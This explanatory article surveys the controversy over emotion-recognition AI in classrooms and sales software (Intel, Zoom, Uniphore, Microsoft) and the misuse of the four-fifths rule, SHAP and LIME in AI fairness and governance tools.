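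Uniphore was less cautious on its website, where it advertised that Q used deep learning to understand complex emotional states from facial movements. Fear and anger were on its list of eight. Aggarwal, who was selling a rival product, told Raconteur that nobody can tell whether a person is fearful or angry "just by looking at their face".

Jason Bell, who works on AI models at Oxford's Saïd Business School, thought that reading emotion this way was possible in principle but wasn't convinced by the current products, partly because many webcams are poor. Timnit Gebru, the former Google researcher, reacted to Uniphore's claims by complaining about "pseudoscience" in AI systems, according to Martechvibe's *Zoom-ing In On Your Emotions. Is It Ethical?*

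The errors may also affect some groups more than others. TechTarget cites a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue of the University of Maryland, who found that software attributed negative emotions to Black people more often than to white people. Rhue's result doesn't show that Intel's system had this fault, but it illustrates why even high average accuracy wouldn't be enough for classroom use.

### Objections from teachers, and Intel's replies

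Intel's system only works if students turn their cameras on, which Dancey's programme doesn't require. Dancey said the question of camera use had become "almost like a social-justice issue". Some students don't want classmates to see where they live. Video also uses battery power and a lot of bandwidth, which can cost money for students using mobile hotspots.

Other people in Kaye's story worried about what schools would do with the results. Todd Richmond, a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, pointed out that a student with personal troubles may have good reason to be distracted. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, asked whether students could contest a wrong reading, and said they "shouldn't have to police how they look". Dancey thought administrators might use the scores against teachers, for instance by holding a class's low "comprehension quotient" against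 someone up for promotion or tenure. Dancey would "think twice" about staying if the university required the system.

Aslan replied that Intel had not designed the system for surveillance and didn't want it used that way. It was meant to coach teachers, not to penalise students. Chasen said that companies had to be careful about people's rights and that the output would be one of several pieces of data. It would make no sense, for example, to mark down a straight-A student because the AI had detected inattention.

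These intentions are sensible, but whether they are followed depends on the customer. As Sampath said, a teacher or administrator could use the results to judge students whether or not Intel intended it. Kaye's story describes no contract term or technical limit that would prevent this. Class could already track how often students raised their hands and, if students agreed to share their screens, let teachers see what they were looking at.

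In a further statement to Protocol four days after publication, Intel representative Mindy Nelson wrote that the company had "no near-term plans to productize the technology" and was doing more research with Class to identify "socio-technical challenges". This was consistent with Aslan's earlier description of the partnership as a research proof of concept, but it was the first time in the story that Intel said it had no product coming soon. Intel also committed to looking for social problems with the system, several of which Kaye's interviewees had already raised. It didn't say how accurate the system would have to be before it was sold, or promise to publish the findings.

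### The campaign against Zoom

Fight for the Future, a US digital rights group, responded to the sales story within days by starting a campaign. Its email to supporters said that Zoom "is testing" software to analyse people's emotions, a stronger claim than Tech Brew's report that the company was researching the idea. Biometric Update's *Reported AI-based emotion recognition by Zoom irks rights advocates* added that Zoom had invested in Observe.ai, which uses emotion AI to analyse customer service conversations.

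On 11 May 2022, 28 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), wrote to Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, asking the company to commit publicly by 20 May to not implementing emotion AI. In Fight for the Future's *Letter to Zoom on Emotion Analysis Software* (2022), the groups called emotion AI pseudoscience and its use in sales manipulative. They said the technology would discriminate against some ethnic groups and people with disabilities. They also feared that employers and schools would punish people for "expressing the wrong emotions", and that the stored data would attract hackers and governments.

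The groups had some reason to expect an answer from Zoom, which had earlier dropped a feature that tracked whether people were paying attention in meetings and reversed a decision to keep end-to-end encryption from free users.

News outlets differed on what the groups were asking for in the letter. Asher-Schapiro (2022), in *Zoom urged by rights groups to rule out 'creepy' AI emotion tech*, distinguished the existing transcript tool from the more advanced plans and wrote that the groups wanted Zoom to scrap the research. Bloomberg, in a report on TechCentral, wrote that they were asking Zoom to abandon Zoom IQ itself. The letter is worded loosely enough to support either reading. Caitlin Seeley George, the campaign's director, also objected to the transcript tool, telling TechTarget that it might misread non-native English speakers and people with disabilities. That tool needs its own tests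 because the evidence about facial expressions doesn't apply to it.

As far as the coverage shows, Zoom never answered the groups publicly. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had no statement for the time being, and Zoom declined an interview with Raconteur. On 29 June a human rights organisation invited the company to respond and received no reply, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zoom did not respond to a letter*.

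Zoom kept the sales tool and later renamed it Zoom Revenue Accelerator. Zoom's *Doubling down on AI-powered solutions for Revenue teams* lists sentiment and engagement among the tool's features. In July 2026, Zoom added Sales Assist, which guides sellers in real time (Zoom, 2026). Software can guide sellers without reading emotions, so the addition doesn't show that Zoom went ahead with its 2022 plans.

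### Microsoft withdraws emotion inference from Azure Face

Azure Face is a Microsoft service that other companies build into their software to analyse faces. On 21 June 2022, alongside the new version of its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft stopped offering new customers the features that purported to infer emotional states. It also withdrew features that estimated gender and age or detected smiles, hair, facial hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

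Microsoft said that its work with internal and external researchers had raised questions about privacy, and that experts didn't agree on what "emotions" are. It had also found that the link between expression and feeling didn't generalise across regions, demographic groups and uses. This is close to Barrett's criticism, and it came from a company that had been selling the technology. Microsoft also said that customers could use these features to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services, a reason that would apply even to accurate software.

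Microsoft did keep the capabilities for what it called controlled accessibility scenarios, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Features that only locate a face or measure the angle of the head stayed generally available.

In Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab pointed out a larger gap, which was that the withdrawal covered Azure Face but not all of Microsoft's work on emotion. The company had a 2020 patent for scoring meetings partly on participants' expressions and body language, and had worked on a system that picked out expressive audience members for the speaker on a video call. McStay wondered whether dropping the Azure features was "an easy win", since they didn't work and were hurting the company's reputation.

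McStay also suggested outside pressures: Europe's draft AI law, the FTC under Lina Khan, and years of criticism from researchers. Neither McStay nor Microsoft cited Protocol's reporting as a factor. The announcement came about two months after Kaye's classroom story, but the timing alone is poor evidence that the story influenced it.

### European limits and the market in 2026

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A European college that used Intel's system to look for bored or confused students would probably be breaking the law. The Irish Times noted in August 2026 that the US has no equivalent workplace ban.

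The ban is harder to apply to sales calls because the customer, whose face Q was built to analyze, is neither at school nor working for the seller, and so isn't obviously protected. But the seller is an employee, and an employer that used the same software to track the seller's emotions could be violating the ban. The Act also defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a tool that works only from transcripts, as Zoom's did in 2022, probably isn't covered.

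Companies are still developing and selling emotion AI. The Irish Times lists patents from Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, but notes that most patents never become products. Imentiv AI, a Californian start-up, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes a growing list of workplace tools, including MorphCast, an app that analyses the emotions of people in meetings.

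Uniphore now calls its sales product Sales Interaction Agent, and *Selling with Empathy* still advertises the company's emotion AI. Uniphore's help pages describe a Zoom app that lets sellers track customers' reactions during a call, so people on Zoom can be subject to emotion AI even if Zoom never builds its own.

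## Fairness tools and the four-fifths rule

One objection to emotion AI was that it may misread some groups of people more often than others. A company can check for such differences with an AI fairness tool, software that measures, and sometimes reduces, gaps in how a model treats groups. Kaye's Protocol story "Why AI fairness tools might actually cause more problems" was about a flaw in some of these tools. Their developers had turned the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law, into code.

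Two short summaries of the story survive, and neither names a tool or a company. Monitaur says that Kaye began to examine the flaws of a rule that companies and government both use widely. Its summary is dated June 2022, which may not be the date of the story itself. In a one-sentence summary, We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, says that coding the rule had sometimes backfired because it took human judgement out of the decision.

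The argument is easier to find, because Watkins, McKenna and Chen had made it that February in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022). McKenna and Chen worked at Parity, an algorithm-auditing company, so they had some commercial interest in the shortcomings of free fairness tools. Their legal argument doesn't depend on that interest, and law scholars have since made the same argument.

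### What the rule measures

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. The rule divides this by the rate of the most successful group:

ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is a warning sign. For example, if an employer selects 30% of women and 60% of men, the ratio is 0.5.

Now suppose the employer selects two of five women and three of five men. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, which also fails. But three and two is the most even way to split five jobs between two groups. If one job had gone to a woman instead of a man, the rule would have flagged the employer for its treatment of men. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives a similar example and concludes that the ratio is quite unreliable for small samples.

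With large samples, the rule can miss a real difference. An employer that selects 4,800 of 10,000 women and 6,000 of 10,000 men passes, because the ratio of the selection rates is exactly 0.8. If men and women had the same chance of selection, the standard error of the gap between their rates, a measure of how much it varies by luck, would be about 0.7 percentage points. The actual gap is 12 points, 17 times the standard error, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

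The result also depends on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, which fails the rule, though the rates differ by only half a percentage point. A less selective employer that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.81. But it rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so Black applicants are nearly three times as likely to be rejected.

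### Why the ratio isn't the legal test

Disparate impact is the US legal concept of a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. As Raghavan and Kim explain, an employment case has up to three steps:

1. The people suing show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice screens out a protected group disproportionately.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
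3. The people suing can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. Few succeed this way.

The ratio matters only at the first step, and even there a court can disregard it. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that it had been no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts". Judges tend to give more weight to tests of statistical significance, such as Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For the employer who hired two women and three men, chance alone would always produce a gap at least that large. But with enough data even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so courts also look at the size of the gap.

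Someone also has to decide whom to compare. Watkins and Chen (2024), in a later version of the 2022 paper, imagine a claim that women are under-represented among firefighters in Brooklyn. The right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some real claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

The rule was never meant to settle such questions. Watkins and Chen trace it to California in 1972 and could find no official reason for the figure of 80%. According to one account of the drafting, the figure was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%, and the rule spared agency staff from running statistical tests they weren't equipped to run. Federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job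 discrimination, then faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap could still be evidence of harm, and a larger one might not be if the numbers were small.

### How the rule got into software

In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues published a formula based on the four-fifths rule and called it "disparate impact". Watkins and Chen write that the formula turned a regulator's reason to look further into a definition of discrimination, and extended a rule about jobs to any yes-or-no decision. They add that it made the comparison with the majority group instead of the group with the highest selection rate.

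That last change can reverse the result. Suppose a company selects 50% of the majority group, 60% of one minority and 45% of another. Under the original rule, the second minority's ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, which fails. Measured against the majority, its ratio is 0.9, which passes. The formula also flags a ratio of exactly 0.8, so it would flag the employer with 20,000 applicants, who passes under the 1978 guidelines.

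Feldman and colleagues had said that they chose 0.8 for notational convenience only. Watkins and Chen acknowledge this, and concede that it is hard to prove that the 2015 paper caused later toolkits to adopt the threshold. But the threshold did spread. AI Fairness 360, which IBM gave to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation in 2020, calculates a "disparate impact ratio". One of its tutorials, on medical spending, says that a fair classifier should typically satisfy:

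1 − min(DI, 1/DI) < 0.2

DI is the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. The smaller of this ratio and its inverse must be above 0.8, which means the ratio must lie between 0.8 and 1.25, so the test catches a gap in either direction. The arithmetic is sensible enough, but nothing in the 1978 guidelines supports that threshold for medical spending. IBM's *Advertising Playbook for AI Fairness 360* extends the toolkit to advertising, another field outside employment.

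AI Fairness 360 can also alter the data. Its Disparate Impact Remover adjusts a feature's values until the groups look alike, while keeping people in the same order within their group. For example, a woman who scored higher than 90% of women on a test would get the same adjusted score as a man who scored higher than 90% of men. Any cut-off on the adjusted score then selects men and women at about the same rate. Watkins and Chen object that this changes the number without anyone finding out why the gap arose. The original test may have been irrelevant to the job, and if so, the employer should probably drop it.

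The hiring-software company pymetrics wrongly called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" in the documentation for its toolkit, Audit-AI. Aequitas, a toolkit developed at the University of Chicago, applied the 0.8-to-1.25 range to other measures, such as false positive rates, and users were told that a model within that range would pass the audit. A demonstration of Salesforce's Einstein software also showed the threshold labeled "Disparate Impact".

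Unlike the other toolkits Watkins and Chen surveyed, Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and warned about applying a measure from one setting in another. But they found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead. By February 2022, developers had downloaded the four open-source toolkits more than 600,000 times. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, since one developer may download a package many times, but the toolkits were clearly popular.

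### When a warning sign becomes a target

An investigator calculates the ratio after an employer has made its decisions, but a developer can calculate it while building the model and keep changing the model until it passes. Raghavan and Kim write that hiring-software companies often test a model for gaps, remove the data that contributes to them, rebuild the model and test again. Researchers have automated this process with software that finds the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8.

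The ratio doesn't measure whether the model picks the right people. A model that selects applicants at random will pass, barring chance variation. So will one that selects half the men on ability and half the women at random. Its ratio is 1.0, but capable women lose out to less capable ones. The women it selects will also do worse in the job on average, which may look like evidence against hiring women.

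A developer can also pass the test without changing the model, either by adding well-qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group to the test data or by picking a cut-off score at which the groups happen to pass at similar rates. If recruiters then work down the ranking from the top, they will still select people from the lower-scoring group at a lower rate. Even when a developer tests honestly, a model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

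Watkins and Chen connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. They also worry that companies will treat a pass as proof of compliance and skip the slower work of finding out why a gap exists. They had no data on how often this happens or whom it has harmed, so this is still a prediction, though a reasonable one given the incentives.

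Developers could test for more than this because they have information that an outside investigator lacks. Their training data records how past employees performed, though nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have performed. Raghavan and Kim want audits before release to also report the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether people from different groups who get the same score go on to perform equally well.

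### The case for keeping the ratio

Raghavan and Kim would still keep comparisons of selection rates as part of an audit. The extra tests rely on records of who did well, which may be biased. If managers used to underrate women, a model that copies their ratings will pass accuracy tests, but comparing selection rates will reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on the ratings. The comparison can also lead developers to look for a better model. Two models may be almost equally accurate but have very different gaps in selection rates between groups, and a developer who never checks the gap has no reason to prefer the fairer one.

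These arguments support any comparison of selection rates, not the 0.8 threshold in particular. The original reason for the shortcut no longer applies, since any laptop can now run Fisher's exact test. But the ratio shows the size of a gap in a form managers can understand, which a significance test alone doesn't. It seems reasonable to calculate both and investigate if either suggests a problem, provided nobody treats a pass as clearance. Raghavan and Kim make the same point about audits, and note that New York City's law on auditing hiring algorithms doesn't protect an employer from a later discrimination claim.

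### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the EEOC issued guidance on hiring software, *Select Issues*, which explained how employers could check whether an algorithm had a disproportionate effect on a protected group. It repeated that the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

That April, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In September, the Associated Press reported, citing an internal memo, that the EEOC would close its remaining disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month.

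Both steps left the law in place. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act, and workers can still sue. According to Raghavan and Kim, most of the case law came from private plaintiffs and civil rights groups. But a lawsuit is expensive, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that AI makes the doctrine more necessary. Few developers set out to discriminate, and a model's workings are often secret or too complex to follow, so it may be impossible to prove that the model treats people differently because of who they are. The Leadership Conference campaigns for civil rights and has an obvious position on this, but it makes a good practical point that outsiders can compare a model's results for different groups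 without seeing inside it.

### Kaye's survey of governance tools

Kaye returned to the four-fifths rule after leaving journalism, in *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a study of AI governance tools that the World Privacy Forum published in December 2023. Governance tools are a broader category that includes questionnaires, checklists and official guidance as well as software. Kaye and Dixon concentrated on tools from governments and international bodies, reviewed research published between 2017 and 2023, and interviewed specialists.

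Kaye and Dixon examined more than 30 tools and related documents, 18 of which met their definition of an AI governance tool. They checked these 18 for three methods that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule used outside its proper setting, and SHAP and LIME, two techniques for explaining a model's decisions. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of these methods.

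| Publisher | What Kaye and Dixon found in the tool |
|---|---|
| Chile's public procurement agency | LIME |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP |
| India's NITI Aayog, a government policy body | SHAP, LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP, LIME |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Fairness 360, SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | AI Fairness 360 |
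| OECD, an intergovernmental economic body | 15 catalogue entries, including Aequitas, AI Fairness 360, SHAP and LIME |

Kaye (2024), in a summary of the study, called the overall figure "worrisome". The figure needs careful interpretation because it counts a passing mention the same as a built-in feature. The Government Accountability Office is listed for naming AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that agencies might consider, and that toolkit contains much besides the four-fifths rule. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is listed partly for SHAP and LIME, although it warned in one of its documents that such techniques could themselves introduce bias. Chile, India and the development bank are listed only for explanation methods.

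That leaves four of the 18 with a link to the four-fifths rule, and only the Singapore authority's tool appears to name it. The study is better evidence of how the rule spreads unnoticed than of how common it is. An official may recommend a well-known toolkit without knowing that it contains a threshold from American hiring law. Kaye and Dixon also cite a 2019 study of 18 companies selling hiring assessments. Three of them explicitly mentioned the rule, and they were using it for hiring, the purpose it was designed for.

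### What is wrong with SHAP and LIME

SHAP divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 to divide a game's winnings among players who cooperated.

A model that scores loan applicants might give an average score of 50, and might give one applicant 70 based on her income alone, 40 based on her debts alone, and 65 based on both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes after debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. Debts subtract 10 points if they come first and 5 if they come after income, so their Shapley value is −7.5. The two values add up to 15, the difference between her score and the average score.

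The arithmetic is sound, but people can easily infer too much from it. The explanation can change depending on which pieces of information someone chooses to count as players. The values also don't tell the applicant what would happen if she paid off her debts. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools couldn't accurately describe what the values meant. Some trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

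LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. The explanation describes this formula, which may match a complicated model poorly. Because LIME picks the altered copies at random, running it twice on the same case can produce different explanations. A developer can fix the random choices so that the explanation repeats, but it may still be wrong. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate LIME's explanations.

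"Faulty" is therefore too blunt a word for either method. Some of the researchers Kaye and Dixon cite think SHAP provides useful insight when people apply it properly. It may well help an engineer who is looking for bugs and can check its suggestions, but it is a much weaker basis for telling someone why a computer refused them a loan.

### Responses to the study

VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* pointed out that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the tools while also building many of the AI systems that the tools measure. The article includes no reply from any of them. The closest thing to a response from a toolmaker predates the study. Watkins and Chen record that the software company H2O.ai, in a 2020 paper on its methods, acknowledged that it was "not clear" whether the 80% threshold was relevant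 to other measures of fairness.

Kaye told VentureBeat that the four-fifths rule wasn't irrelevant, but that people were applying it "in contexts that have nothing to do with employment". The study recommends that every tool come with instructions on where to use it and where not to, the results of any testing, and the names of whoever paid for it. Dixon said the OECD, whose catalogue had the most entries with criticised methods, had already shown it was willing to work on improvements. Dixon thought six months of concentrated effort could make a meaningful difference.
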